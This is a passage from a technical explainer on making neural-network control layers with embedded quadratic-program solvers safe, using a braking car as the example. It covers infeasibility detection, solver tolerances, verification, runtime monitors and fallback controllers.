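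A library's infeasibility test may itself contain an error. Butler's paper prints the second inequality with +ε on the right instead of OSQP's −ε. With that sign, the test accepts weights that don't prove infeasibility. For example, if the equation x = 1 appears twice, the weights (1, −1) give Aᵀδy = 0 and a sum of 0, so they would pass the printed test even though x = 1 solves both equations.

To find out how an installed version behaves, the designer can give the layer the braking problem at 20 m and see whether it raises an error, returns a status or simply outputs a number. Documentation and old bug reports are not enough to establish this. The test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating after every software update.

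### False alarms and misses near the boundary

A solver works to a tolerance, so it cannot separate feasible from infeasible problems exactly. With its default settings, OSQP can report a problem as "solved" when Ax and z differ by up to 0.001 plus 0.001 times the largest entry of either. At full braking, this allows a mismatch of about 0.009 m/s². The table shows which of OSQP's tests can succeed for the braking layer at 20 m/s and distances near the true limit of 25 m.

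| Distance estimate | Braking required | Solution exists? | Can pass as solved? | Can pass as infeasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.01 m | 7.997 m/s² | Yes | Yes | No |
| 25.00 m | 8.000 m/s² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 24.95 m | 8.016 m/s² | No | Yes | Yes |
| 24.90 m | 8.032 m/s² | No | No | Yes |

At 24.95 m, an acceleration of −8.008 violates both the brake limit and the stopping rule by 0.008, so OSQP can accept it as a solution. The brakes deliver only −8, and the car hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. At 25 m, a = −8 is a solution, but OSQP can wrongly report the problem as infeasible, because the vector δy = (−0.9999, 1) gives Aᵀδy = 0.0001 and a sum of −0.0008, which passes the infeasibility test.

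The false alarm arises because an approximate certificate rules out only small solutions. Any feasible x satisfies

uᵀδy₊ + lᵀδy₋ ≥ δyᵀAx ≥ −‖Aᵀδy‖ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + …)

so the absolute values of its entries must add up to at least −(uᵀδy₊ + lᵀδy₋)/‖Aᵀδy‖. At 25 m this ratio is 0.0008/0.0001 = 8, exactly the size of the solution that the test missed. At 20 m the same vector gives about 20,000. No permitted acceleration is larger than 8, so there the approximate certificate is a proof. A program that knows the limits on each variable can make this comparison whenever the solver reports infeasibility.

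Poor scaling makes false reports of infeasibility more likely. The constraint 0.00001x ≥ 1 has the solution x = 100,000, but δy = −1 passes both of OSQP's tests for infeasibility. Measuring x in larger units prevents this error.

EIQP reports infeasibility if τ is smaller than κ. When it stops, the product τκ is about ε/(n + 1), which is about 10⁻⁸ for n = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶. A clear feasible result might then be τ = 0.1 and κ = 10⁻⁷. If both are close to 10⁻⁴, the comparison is weak evidence, and the program should treat the problem as undecided.

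The tolerance in EIQP also applies to the rescaled problem. If the solver divided the data by σ, the violation of an original constraint can be as large as σε/τ. With σ = 1,000, τ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this limit is 0.001, which is 100,000 times the tolerance the user set.

Smaller tolerances narrow the band of uncertain problems but take more iterations. The designer should choose the tolerances based on how much physical error the machine can tolerate. For the braking layer, an error of 0.009 m/s² is too large if the car has to stop exactly at the obstacle, but harmless if the distance estimate already includes a margin of half a metre.

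### Checks after every solve

Each solver uses its own criteria for reporting a problem as "solved". Baicev and colleagues found that the statuses from different solvers were not comparable, so they modified the open-source solvers to use the same criteria. Because they could not modify Gurobi, they checked its solutions separately and solved the problem again with tighter tolerances whenever a solution failed. A control program can likewise run its own checks on the answer, whatever status the solver reports.

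The first check has to be that every entry of the problem data, the answer and the multipliers is finite, because later checks may accept NaN. Any > or ≤ comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects an answer if its violation is greater than 0.01 would accept one whose violation is NaN. Accepting an answer only if its violation is at most 0.01 avoids this.

The program then substitutes the answer into the original constraints and calculates each violation in physical units. It should use the data as the network produced them, before any scaling, clamping or change to the singular values. This check would have caught qpth's silent failure. At 20 m, for example, every possible acceleration violates the brake limit or the stopping rule by at least 1 m/s², so no answer can pass. More generally, an infeasible problem can pass only if some answer keeps every violation within the tolerance.

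A feasible answer may still be far from optimal, which the duality gap measures:

gap = xᵀQx + qᵀx + bᵀν + hᵀλ

If λ ≥ 0 and the stationarity condition holds, the cost of a feasible x exceeds the optimum by at most the duality gap. In the braking layer at 40 m, the correct answer a = −5 with λ = 10 gives a gap of 50 − 50 = 0. If the solver returned a = −6 with λ = 12, the gap would be 72 − 60 = 12, while the actual excess cost would be 36 − 25 = 11. The calculation uses the multipliers, so the layer has to return them along with x.

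A large gap is usually less serious than a violated constraint. Braking at 6 m/s² when 5 m/s² is enough is uncomfortable but still stops the car in time. The program should therefore report the two separately, so that the component choosing the fallback can treat them differently.

Finally, the program has to measure the elapsed time from when the camera records the image, so that the total includes the network, the solver and the checks. The solver's own time limit covers only part of this total, and a solver that reads the clock only between groups of iterations can exceed that limit.

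A late answer can be wrong even if it passed every other check. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the image shows an obstacle 25.5 m away. The layer correctly returns −7.84 m/s². If the brakes receive this command 50 milliseconds after the image was taken, the car has travelled another metre and is 24.5 m from the obstacle. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 8.16 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

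## Testing a range of inputs beforehand and screening them in operation

Checks on each answer find a failure only when it happens, and the car may then have only milliseconds to react. Designers can rule out some failures before deployment. If they can state the range of inputs the layer will receive, they may be able to prove that every input in that range gives an optimisation problem that has a solution.

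### Proving that every input in a range leaves a solution

To prove feasibility, the designer bounds the network's outputs over the whole input range, then checks that the layer has a solution for every value within those bounds. At 20 m/s, the braking layer has a solution for every distance estimate of at least 25 m. If the designer can prove that the estimate always lies between 30 and 55 m, the layer is feasible over the whole input range. If the best provable bounds are 22 and 55 m, the proof fails because 22 is below 25. The layer may still be feasible for every input, since the network may never output an estimate below 25 m.

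A very small network shows how this happens. Let x measure how much brighter (positive) or darker (negative) an image is than normal, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let the network compute

d = 55 − 25 max(0, x) − 8 max(0, −x)

The true estimates range from 30 m at x = 1 to 55 m at x = 0. Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through one operation at a time. Each max term lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives a lower limit of 55 − 25 − 8 = 22 m for d. No image can produce that value, because it would have to be both brighter and darker than normal.

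*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses CROWN, a method that encloses each such function between two straight lines, with both lines expressed in terms of x. On this range, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2, which gives d ≥ 38.5 − 8.5x. The lowest value of this bound is 30 m, at x = 1, so the proof succeeds.

In a large network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that if the bound falls short, the result is "unknown" until the tool tightens the bound or finds an input that fails. Branch and bound tightens it by splitting the range. Splitting at x = 0 leaves only one max term active on each side, so even interval propagation gives the correct minimum of 30 m. With enough time, the full version of CROWN always settles the question, but it may need an impractical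 number of splits.

Branch and bound can also search for the worst input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the program records the lowest value found at an actual input and discards every part of the range whose lower bound is higher. If the value being minimised is a feasibility margin, the designer gets a proven minimum and an input to inspect.

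Bounding the margin itself is usually better than bounding each output separately. Suppose a network outputs a lower limit x and an upper limit x + 1, for x between 0 and 3. Separate bounds allow a lower limit of 3 with an upper limit of 1, even though the upper limit is always 1 above the lower. Bounding the difference avoids this false alarm. In the braking layer, the margin is 16d − v², so if d is proven to be at least 30 m, the margin is non-negative at every speed v up to about 21.9 m/s.

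The proof covers only inputs in the stated range. At x = 1.3, the small network outputs 22.5 m and the braking problem has no solution, even though the proof for −1 to 1 is still correct. For a camera, the range is often every image whose pixel values differ only slightly from those of a given photograph. The proof then covers slight noise in that photograph, but not fog or a different obstacle.

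The proof also does not show that the estimates are accurate. If an obstacle 30 m away is estimated to be 55 m away, the optimisation problem still has a solution, but the solution is wrong.

### What researchers have verified so far

Bound propagation can't pass through an iterative solver because, as Giraud and colleagues note, the solver has no closed formula. The designer can still prove feasibility, since that needs bounds only on the problem data. To verify the layer's answer as well, the designer has to replace the solver with the problem's optimality conditions.

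*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) encodes the QP's optimality conditions with a binary variable for each inequality. One value forces the inequality to hold with equality, and the other forces its multiplier to be zero. Similar variables describe each neuron that computes max(0, z). The network and the QP together become one mixed-integer program, whose solution gives the exact worst case over the input range.

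They verified a controller for a power converter with two state variables. The controller contained a QP layer with three variables and imitated a larger MPC controller. Its control signal, which ranged from 0 to 1, differed from the larger controller's by at most 0.24, and a further calculation proved that the converter remained stable. An ordinary network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons differed from a robust MPC controller by at most 0.073, within the robust controller's tolerance of 0.1. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses the same encoding for a QP that moves a network's output to the nearest safe control.

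The encoding of Schwan and colleagues requires the QP to be feasible for every input in the range, because the search for the worst case skips infeasible inputs, which have no values that satisfy the optimality conditions. The encoding also requires constant matrices and right-hand sides that are linear in the layer's input, so a braking network would have to output the required braking instead of the distance. If a required braking of 9 m/s² made the QP infeasible, the search would skip that case and could wrongly indicate that the car always stops in time.

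The designer therefore has to prove feasibility first. One way is to encode the relaxed layer, which always has a solution, and search for the input that needs the most slack. If the penalty is high enough, a maximum of zero proves that the original layer is always feasible. A maximum above zero shows how serious the worst case is. For distance estimates between 22 and 55 m, it would be about 1.1 m/s².

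Exact methods become slow as networks grow, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons and constraints. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) reduces the solving time by calculating tighter bounds for the network's neurons beforehand. Tighter bounds matter most in proofs that span several control steps, where the bounds from one step feed into the next.

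Examples from power grids are larger, although these networks predict grid settings directly and contain no optimisation layer. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) uses mixed-integer programming to find the largest violation over a whole range of electricity demand, and the demand that causes it. Giraud and colleagues use bound propagation to verify networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons, for grids with 57 to 793 connection points. Each load could vary from 60% to 100% of its nominal value, and the search was limited to 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

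The table compares tests and proofs for the largest grid. It gives the worst violation of the generators' power limits, in the scaled units that power engineers use.

| Network's output | Training | Worst of 5,000 test cases | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator settings | Ordinary | 0.00 | 38.86 |
| Generator settings | Penalised for loose or unsafe bounds | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| Voltages | Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 |
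| Voltages | Penalised for loose or unsafe bounds | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. Some of the gap exists because the time limit stopped the search while the bounds were still loose. Adding the bounds to the training objective greatly reduced the proven limits, but increased the training time of the largest voltage network by 42%.

Narrowing the range of loads towards a single point also reduced the limits for the networks that predict generator settings to at most 5% of their original values. The limits for the voltage networks stayed high because the formulas that convert voltages into power made the bounds loose even over tiny ranges.

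Bounds can also prove that part of a range is unusable. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) tests whether every input in a set leads to a negative objective value in a power-dispatch problem. If the test confirms this, each input breaks a constraint, produces negative social welfare, or both, but the test does not show which.

### Searching for failures when a proof is out of reach

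A network that processes full camera images may be too large to verify. The designer can then search for inputs that reduce the feasibility margin. For a general layer, the margin is the largest t for which every inequality can hold with t to spare:

maximise t  subject to  Ax = b  and  Gx + t ≤ h

In the braking layer at 20 m/s, t is 1.5 m/s² at 40 m, zero at 25 m and −1 m/s² at 20 m. As long as the equalities are consistent, t is defined for both feasible and infeasible problems, so the search can follow its gradient from a feasible problem to an infeasible one. Wong and colleagues use gradients in a similar way to make a constraint matrix singular.

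The result of a search can depend on where it starts. Suppose the small network above can receive any brightness from −1 to 1.3. A search that starts at x = −0.5 moves to x = −1 and stops at an estimate of 47 m, because every small change from there increases the estimate. A search that starts at x = 0.1 reaches x = 1.3 and finds the failure at 22.5 m. The designer should therefore start searches from many different images, and can't treat an unsuccessful search as proof that no failure exists.

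Gradient search can miss changes that no attacker designed, so testers also need a collection of shifted inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists causes such as blurred cameras, unexpectedly heavy rain and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. It also distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from inputs outside the conditions that the designer intended. For example, a rare European traffic sign may be unfamiliar to a European car's network even though the car is supposed to handle it.

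*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tests an electricity network controller on four kinds of shift: corrupted measurements, artificial events such as demand surges, altered patterns over time, and data from other sources. For the braking layer, these could be noisy images, simulated fog, unusual changes between successive frames, and recordings from another city.

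These inputs may never trigger some of the solver's failures, so testers should also inject failures deliberately. They can replace the solver with a test program that returns a chosen fault:

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| Status "infeasible" at 20 m | Start the fallback before the deadline |
| −3 m/s² with status "solved" at 20 m | Reject the answer, which violates the stopping rule by 7 m/s² |
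| NaN with status "solved" | Reject the answer before it reaches the brakes |
| A correct answer that arrives 200 ms late | Discard it and use the fallback |
| An error that stops a whole batch | Give every input in the batch an answer or a fallback |

Testers should inject each fault both once and many times in a row. For example, a fallback that repeats the previous command may work for one missed answer but not for twenty.

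### What to record

For each group of test inputs, testers should record how often the original problem was infeasible, because an average over all the groups could hide a high rate in fog if most of the images are clear. Testers should also record the largest violation of each constraint in physical units, the share of missed deadlines and the longest delay.

The record should also show how often the fallback took over, for how long, and whether it was necessary. Without this information, a system that rejects every image would appear to have no failures.

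If 5,000 independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.06% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a controller that solves 20 problems a second would fail every 83 seconds on average. Successive video frames are not independent, so 5,000 frames from one drive provide much weaker evidence than 5,000 separate situations.

### Three ways to screen inputs in operation

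A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the current input with the training data. It may measure the distance to the nearest training examples or the disagreement between separately trained networks. A direct test examines the problem data instead. In the braking layer, it checks whether d is positive and at least v²/16.

The two screens detect different failures, as these examples at 20 m/s show:

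| Situation | Estimate | Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car 22 m away, clear image | 22 m | No alarm | Alarm: no solution |
| Obstacle 30 m away in fog | 40 m | Alarm | No alarm, but the car hits the obstacle |
| Unusually coloured obstacle 40 m away | 40 m | False alarm | No alarm |
| Obstacle 30 m away, clear image | 40 m | No alarm | No alarm, but the car hits the obstacle |

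In the last case, the network makes an error on an ordinary image and both screens miss it. Detecting such an error requires independent information, such as a radar measurement.

A learned feasibility predictor is a second network trained to predict whether the solver will find a solution. At best, it matches the direct test, so it is unnecessary for the braking layer, where that test is a single comparison. It could help in a large layer with too many conditions to check. But it learns from examples and can be wrong on unfamiliar problem data, so the solver's own checks are still needed even when it predicts "feasible". A prediction of "infeasible" is a good reason to prepare the fallback early.

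A predictor is more useful if it outputs something that the program can verify. It could output a point x, which proves feasibility if it satisfies every constraint, or a vector of weights, which proves infeasibility if it meets the conditions of Farkas' lemma. Checking either one takes little time. If neither passes, the solver has to determine whether the problem is feasible.

### Monitoring safety directly

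In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that a monitor should predict danger instead of detecting unfamiliar behaviour. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these changes, the pole stayed upright even though the movements were very unlike those in training.

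Their monitor uses a vehicle's last five states to predict the next five. It calculates how much the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the required minimum, and raises an alarm if this clearance is smaller than an error margin C. The monitor sets C so that a fraction δₜ of past errors exceed it, and updates this fraction at every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest known prediction overestimated the clearance by more than C, and 0 otherwise. Each such error lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to increase C, and each prediction without one raises δₜ by 0.0005. The changes balance when one prediction in ten overestimates the clearance by more than C. The system also saves situations that it predicted badly and uses them to train additional predictors.

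The table gives recall, the share of dangerous situations that the monitor predicted, followed by precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

| Test | No error margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car with five laser rays missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Small car with the noisiest laser data | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
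| Race car with five other vehicles | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With retraining, the alarms came almost five steps ahead on average, close to the maximum possible. But retraining requires earlier examples of the same condition, so the recall of 56% is more relevant when the laser rays first go missing.

The method guarantees only a long-run average, but the guarantee holds however the inputs change. With these settings, the share of predictions within the margin can be up to 21/T below 90% after T steps, so the guaranteed minimum for a 200-step run is 79.5%. The errors could also all occur just before a collision.

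Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the exact positions of the vehicle and the obstacles. A monitor that relied on the braking network's distance estimate would be subject to the same errors as that estimate.

### Choosing the threshold for an alarm

A detector also needs a threshold, and Zhang sets it using cases where the controller performed badly. The controller learned to run an electricity distribution network, and several other networks estimated the long-term result of each action. The more these estimates disagreed, the higher the uncertainty score. The calibration works as follows:

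1. Run the controller on cases that it did not see in training and compare it with a reference controller.
2. Keep the cases where it had a much higher constraint cost or a much lower reward than the reference.
3. Calculate the uncertainty score for each of these harmful cases.
4. Choose the share of harmful cases that the detector may miss, and set the threshold so that this share scores below it.

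For the braking layer, the designer could collect 200 images where the distance estimate is dangerously long. To miss no more than 5% of them, the designer would set the threshold just above the tenth-lowest score.

With a permitted miss rate of 10%, Zhang's system switched to its fallback in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in the critical cases. At 20%, it switched in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. The test episodes contained deliberately shifted conditions, so normal operation might need the fallback less often. The calibration uses only harmful cases and does not limit unnecessary switches. The permitted miss rate applies only to new harmful cases that resemble those used for calibration.

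A good detector of unfamiliar inputs may be poor at identifying harmful ones. Zhang measured how often detectors scored an unfamiliar case above a familiar one. The disagreement score from five networks did so 97.9% of the time, and four standard novelty detectors did so between 96.7% and 97.7% of the time. But among the unfamiliar cases, the disagreement score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward, while the standard detectors had correlations between −0.22 and −0.16, so their higher scores tended to go with slightly smaller losses.

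Scores from separately trained groups of networks are not on the same scale, so Zhang calibrates a new threshold for each group. A designer who retrains the braking network's detector would have to recalibrate its threshold before using the detector.

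## Choosing a fallback and switching to it

When the solver fails or the program rejects its answer, the fallback supplies the command that the brakes need before the control period ends.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a control period of 50 milliseconds. In the last period the network estimated a distance of 40 m, and the layer braked at 5 m/s². The new estimate is 20 m, and the layer has no solution. The car moved only 1 m between the two images and the obstacle is stationary, so at least one estimate is wrong. The program can't determine which, so the fallback has to be acceptable in both cases.

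| Fallback | What it needs to be valid |
|---|---|
| A fixed default action | The action is acceptable in every state where the program might use it |
| The last action | Conditions have hardly changed, and the program repeats the action only briefly |
| The rest of the previous plan | The plan ends in a state where the machine can safely stay, and its predictions still hold |
| A relaxed answer | The hard constraints are consistent, the price on violations is high enough, and the solver finishes in time |
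| A verified backup controller | The machine is in a state from which the controller works, and the real system lies within the range of models that the designer verified |
| A slower, more reliable solver | The machine can wait for the answer |
| A human | The person has time to understand the situation, and something else keeps the machine safe until then |

The next table compares some of these options for the car. The last column gives the distance that a following car must keep to avoid a collision if the gap is really 40 m. This distance is for a following car that is also travelling at 20 m/s, reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 m/s².

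| Fallback | Braking | If the gap is 20 m | If the gap is 40 m | Distance a following car needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 8 m/s² | Hits at 8.9 m/s | Stops after 25 m | 20 m |
| Relaxed answer with a price of 12 | 6 m/s² | Hits at 12.6 m/s | Stops after 33.3 m | 11.7 m |
| Last action | 5 m/s² | Hits at 14.1 m/s | Stops after 40 m | 6.7 m |
| No braking | 0 | Hits at 20 m/s | Hits at 20 m/s | None before the impact |

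The last row shows what happens if a program replaces a missing answer with zero. Solving the relaxed problem with a penalty of at least 16 gives the same answer as full braking.

Full braking is best if the gap is 20 m. If the gap is 40 m, full braking stops the car 15 m earlier than necessary. This does no harm on an empty road, but a car following 15 m behind would hit it at a relative speed of 8 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² instead would have left the following car about 8 m to spare.

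Repeating the last action and following the rest of the previous plan give the same result here, because the plan was to brake at 5 m/s² until the car stopped. They differ for a robot whose solver failed halfway through a turn. Repeating the last action would keep the robot turning, while following the previous plan would straighten it out.

### Handing over while the fallback still works

A backup controller is useful only if it takes over early enough. The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified controller, such as a network with an optimisation layer, with a simpler one that the designer has verified. A small decision module chooses between them in every period, using the unverified controller only if the verified one could still keep the system safe afterwards.

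For the car, the verified controller is full braking, which works from any state with v² ≤ 16d. The worst command the network could send is to accelerate at 3 m/s². A car that starts at 20 m/s and accelerates at this rate for 50 milliseconds travels 1 m and then needs 25.4 m to stop. The module therefore has to hand over when the obstacle is 26.4 m away. If it waited until 25 m and the car coasted for the next 50 milliseconds, the car would travel another metre before braking and hit the obstacle at 4 m/s.

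This test also catches dangerous answers that the solver reports as successful. Suppose the control period is one second and the layer uses the weak rule, which only forbids the car from passing the obstacle within the next second. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, the layer returns a = 0. One second later only 10 m remain, and even full braking ends in a collision at 15.5 m/s. The decision module would have detected that the next state violates v² ≤ 16d and started braking immediately, which stops the car within 25 m.

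A predictive safety filter uses the same idea but changes the proposed control as little as possible, instead of replacing it. It solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖²  subject to  a plan u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that satisfies every constraint and ends in the terminal set

and applies u₀. At 30 m with one-second periods, the first action must leave the car in a state from which full braking works. The new speed is 20 + a and the new distance is 10 − a/2, so the condition is

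(20 + a)² ≤ 16(10 − a/2).

The smallest change from a = 0 that satisfies it is a = −5.67. The Simplex architecture would have applied −8 from the start.

The shifted-plan proof guarantees that the filter's next problem has a solution if the model and the state estimate are correct. It also supplies a fallback for when the filter's solver fails. The program applies the next control in the stored plan, and uses the terminal controller once the plan runs out.

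Both designs need a terminal or backup set before the system runs. Daş and colleagues note that designers can often construct one around an equilibrium that a controller can stabilise, such as hovering for a quadrotor, and then verify that the controller keeps the system in the set for every model in the assumed range.

### A fixed default or a stored plan

Wong and colleagues argue that a default action cannot solve the problem of NaN outputs in driving. On a motorway, for example, the safest response to a speed-limit sign depends on whether the car needs to change lanes and how fast the car in front is going. They conclude that no rule can supply a safe default, because there are infinitely many possible contexts.

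The braking example supports them only for a single fixed action. Only full braking avoids an obstacle 25 m away, but it causes a collision when the obstacle is 40 m away and a car is following 15 m behind. A rule that takes the context as input can still cover infinitely many contexts, as the formula −v²/(2d) does for speeds and distances.

A more flexible option is to compute the fallback one period earlier, while the solver still works. With the obstacle at 40 m and the other car 15 m behind, braking at any constant rate between 5 and about 6.7 m/s² avoids both. The program can choose 5.8 m/s², check it in simulation and store it. If the layer returns NaN in the next period, the car follows the stored plan, which already accounts for the other car.

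A stored plan accounts only for the information the program had when it computed the plan. If the obstacle is really 20 m away, the car will brake too gently. The plan also has to end with the car at rest, because an attacker who can cause one NaN may be able to cause one in every period.

The singular-value defence that Wong and colleagues propose also needs a fallback, because a system that rejects an answer with a large error estimate still has to do something else.

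*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) uses a stored plan for a simulated robot that balances on a ball. An MPC planner computes a new 2.5-second path ten times a second, and a separate controller follows it. The planner predicts where moving obstacles will go and enlarges each one by a margin that grows from 1.7 cm at the start of the plan to 61 cm at the end. Vu and Nguyen set these margins from recorded prediction errors, so that at each step an obstacle's true position falls within the margin about 90% of the time.

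The obstacle constraints have slack variables with a high linear penalty, so the problem always has a solution. But the problem is not convex, and the solver may still fail to find one. If it fails, the planner keeps the previous plan, with its original timing, instead of using an unfinished answer.

The table shows the results of 30 random scenarios with two obstacles each. All three planners had slack variables.

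| Planner | Runs with a collision | Median of the smallest clearance | Replans that needed slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the obstacles' future paths | 0 | 13.1 cm | 0% |
| Assumes constant velocity | 7 | 6.5 cm | 5.4% |
| Assumes constant velocity, with error margins | 0 | 28.0 cm | 4.6% |

With hard constraints, the solver would have failed at 3% to 6% of the replans. Slack prevented those failures but not the collisions, which disappeared only when the planner added the error margins. In a 90-second run among three obstacles, however, the robot still collided once with the margins, compared with three times without them. The method also failed when obstacles turned more sharply than those in the recorded data.

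Vu and Nguyen do not separately measure the effect of keeping the previous plan. Their planner doesn't require a plan to end with the robot at rest. The robot needs about 1.9 seconds to stop from its top speed, so if the solver failed repeatedly, the robot could reach the end of its last plan while still moving.

### A best-effort answer or a proof of infeasibility

Solver designers disagree about what a solver should return when a controller's constraints contradict each other. Papatheodorou and colleagues designed Elastic ODYN to return the best available answer. This can be preferable in nonlinear control, where a program solves a series of QPs that approximate the real problem. One of these QPs can be infeasible even though the real problem has a solution. Stopping at the first proof of infeasibility would then leave a solvable problem unsolved, whereas the elastic solver can relax that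 QP and continue.

Wu and colleagues designed EIQP to detect infeasibility before the deadline so that a backup controller can take over. If neither a solution nor a finding of infeasibility arrives in time, the machine runs without feedback. They argue that softening the constraints always gives an approximate solution and makes it hard to guarantee that MPC remains stable.

With a large enough linear penalty on constraint violations, a relaxed problem gives the exact solution whenever one exists, so relaxation is not always approximate. When the original problem has no solution, the relaxed answer is approximate. It keeps the violation small in the current problem but guarantees nothing about the next one. A verified backup controller does give a guarantee about the next problem, as long as the machine is still in a state from which the controller works.

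This suggests using both the backup controller and the relaxed answer. If the machine is inside the backup controller's safe set, the program should switch to that controller. Outside the set, the backup has no safety guarantee, and the relaxed answer may be the best action left.

The disagreement is also partly about speed. In the tests in *ElastiQP* (2026), solvers with hard constraints sometimes took dangerously long to report that a robot's control problem was infeasible. ElastiQP itself was about 20 to 40 times faster than the next best method, but some other relaxed solvers were too slow or unreliable. ProxQP's closest-feasible mode could not return a solution fast enough for control. DAQP's soft mode was much faster, but its total constraint violation was significantly larger than necessary. qpax failed to converge on some of the harder problems, even at a looser tolerance. A program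 that relies on a relaxed answer therefore still needs a deadline and a second fallback.

*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that runs on an ordinary industrial computer and regulates a simulated chemical reactor. Most of the controller's inequality constraints are soft, because an infeasible problem would leave the reactor without a control input.

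Kamaldar (2026), in *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation*, describes a safety filter that returns both an action and a verdict. A neural network represents the control barrier function, which gives one linear constraint on the controls. The filter works as follows:

1. Find the largest value that the constrained quantity can reach within the actuator limits.
2. If this value satisfies the constraint, return the permitted control closest to the requested one that also satisfies it.
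3. Otherwise, return the permitted control that violates the constraint least. If several do equally well, return the one closest to the requested control.
4. In both cases, report whether the constraint could be satisfied.

For the braking layer at 20 m/s, this filter would return −8 at both 25 m and 20 m, like the clamped stopping rule, but it would report the 20 m case as infeasible.

When each control has only an upper and a lower limit, the filter doesn't need a general QP solver. It searches a short list of points where a control reaches one of its limits, and the same search gives either the filtered control or the least-violating one. Kamaldar timed the complete step on a small microcontroller at 1,000 random states for each of three tasks.

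| Task | States where no permitted control satisfied the constraint | Median time | Slowest time observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 0 | 98 µs | 105 µs |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 8 | 237 µs | 244 µs |
| Pendulum | 285 | 511 µs | 522 µs |

The times include the states where the filter used its fallback, so the fallback adds no delay beyond them. Computing the derivatives in a conventional way was faster still, with median times of 49, 170 and 273 µs. However, the slowest observed time is not a proven upper limit. The states were random samples, so the 285 failures cannot be used to estimate how often a real pendulum would need the fallback.

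Kamaldar did not verify that the trained networks were valid barrier functions, and the least-violating control can still be unsafe. The method also handles only one constraint besides the actuator limits. With several such constraints, the designer would again have to decide which violation matters most.

### Preparing slow fallbacks in advance

Some fallbacks take too long to compute after a failure. Wong and colleagues reject a general method for repairing infeasible problems because one repair can require solving tens to hundreds of further optimisation problems. Gracia and colleagues' industrial controller takes a few seconds per solution, which is acceptable for the reactor it controls. The same delay would be too long for a car, which at 20 m/s would travel a distance equal to its stopping distance in 1.25 seconds.

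*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), presents FORTRESS, which does its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. While a drone flies normally, a model that interprets both images and text identifies places where the drone could land, and a language model lists possible dangers, such as people nearby or high temperatures. When a monitor raises an alarm, a planner looks for a path that avoids these dangers and leads to one of the stored landing places. If it finds none, it tries another place.

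The table gives the average time for each step during a test on a real drone.

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find landing places | In advance | 5.8 s |
| List dangers | In advance | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds for recognising danger | In advance | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check a location for danger | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan the path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

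To check a location, FORTRESS converts a description of nearby objects into a vector and measures how close it is to the vector for each danger. It sets the thresholds for closeness using descriptions of safe scenes. This lets the system accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one.

Ganai and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe descriptions that a method classified correctly. The best vector model for each test scored 0.97 for boats, 0.90 for road vehicles and 0.90 for a four-legged robot on a building site. Asking a reasoning model directly scored 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87 at best. But a different vector model was best in each test, and the one that scored 0.97 for boats scored only 0.73 for the robot. A designer has to choose the model beforehand and can't assume it will reach 0.90 in a new environment.

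In simulation, FORTRESS also produced safe paths more often than two earlier methods. However, the stored landing places don't move, and each danger has an avoidance zone of fixed size. In the real-world test, an external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the test did not cover localisation errors.

A drone can hover while it plans for 1.28 seconds. In that time, a car at 20 m/s travels 25.6 m, which is more than it needs to stop. A car could use a prepared destination, such as the hard shoulder, only if a faster fallback controlled it while the planner ran.

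A human takeover has the same limitation. A driver who takes two seconds to understand the situation has travelled 40 m, so the system must first bring the car to a state where it can wait. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) recommends linking each safety requirement to a measurable signal, a control action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for dealing with the problem. For the car, the signal could be the shortfall in braking, the action could be full braking, and the person could be a remote operator who decides whether the car may continue.

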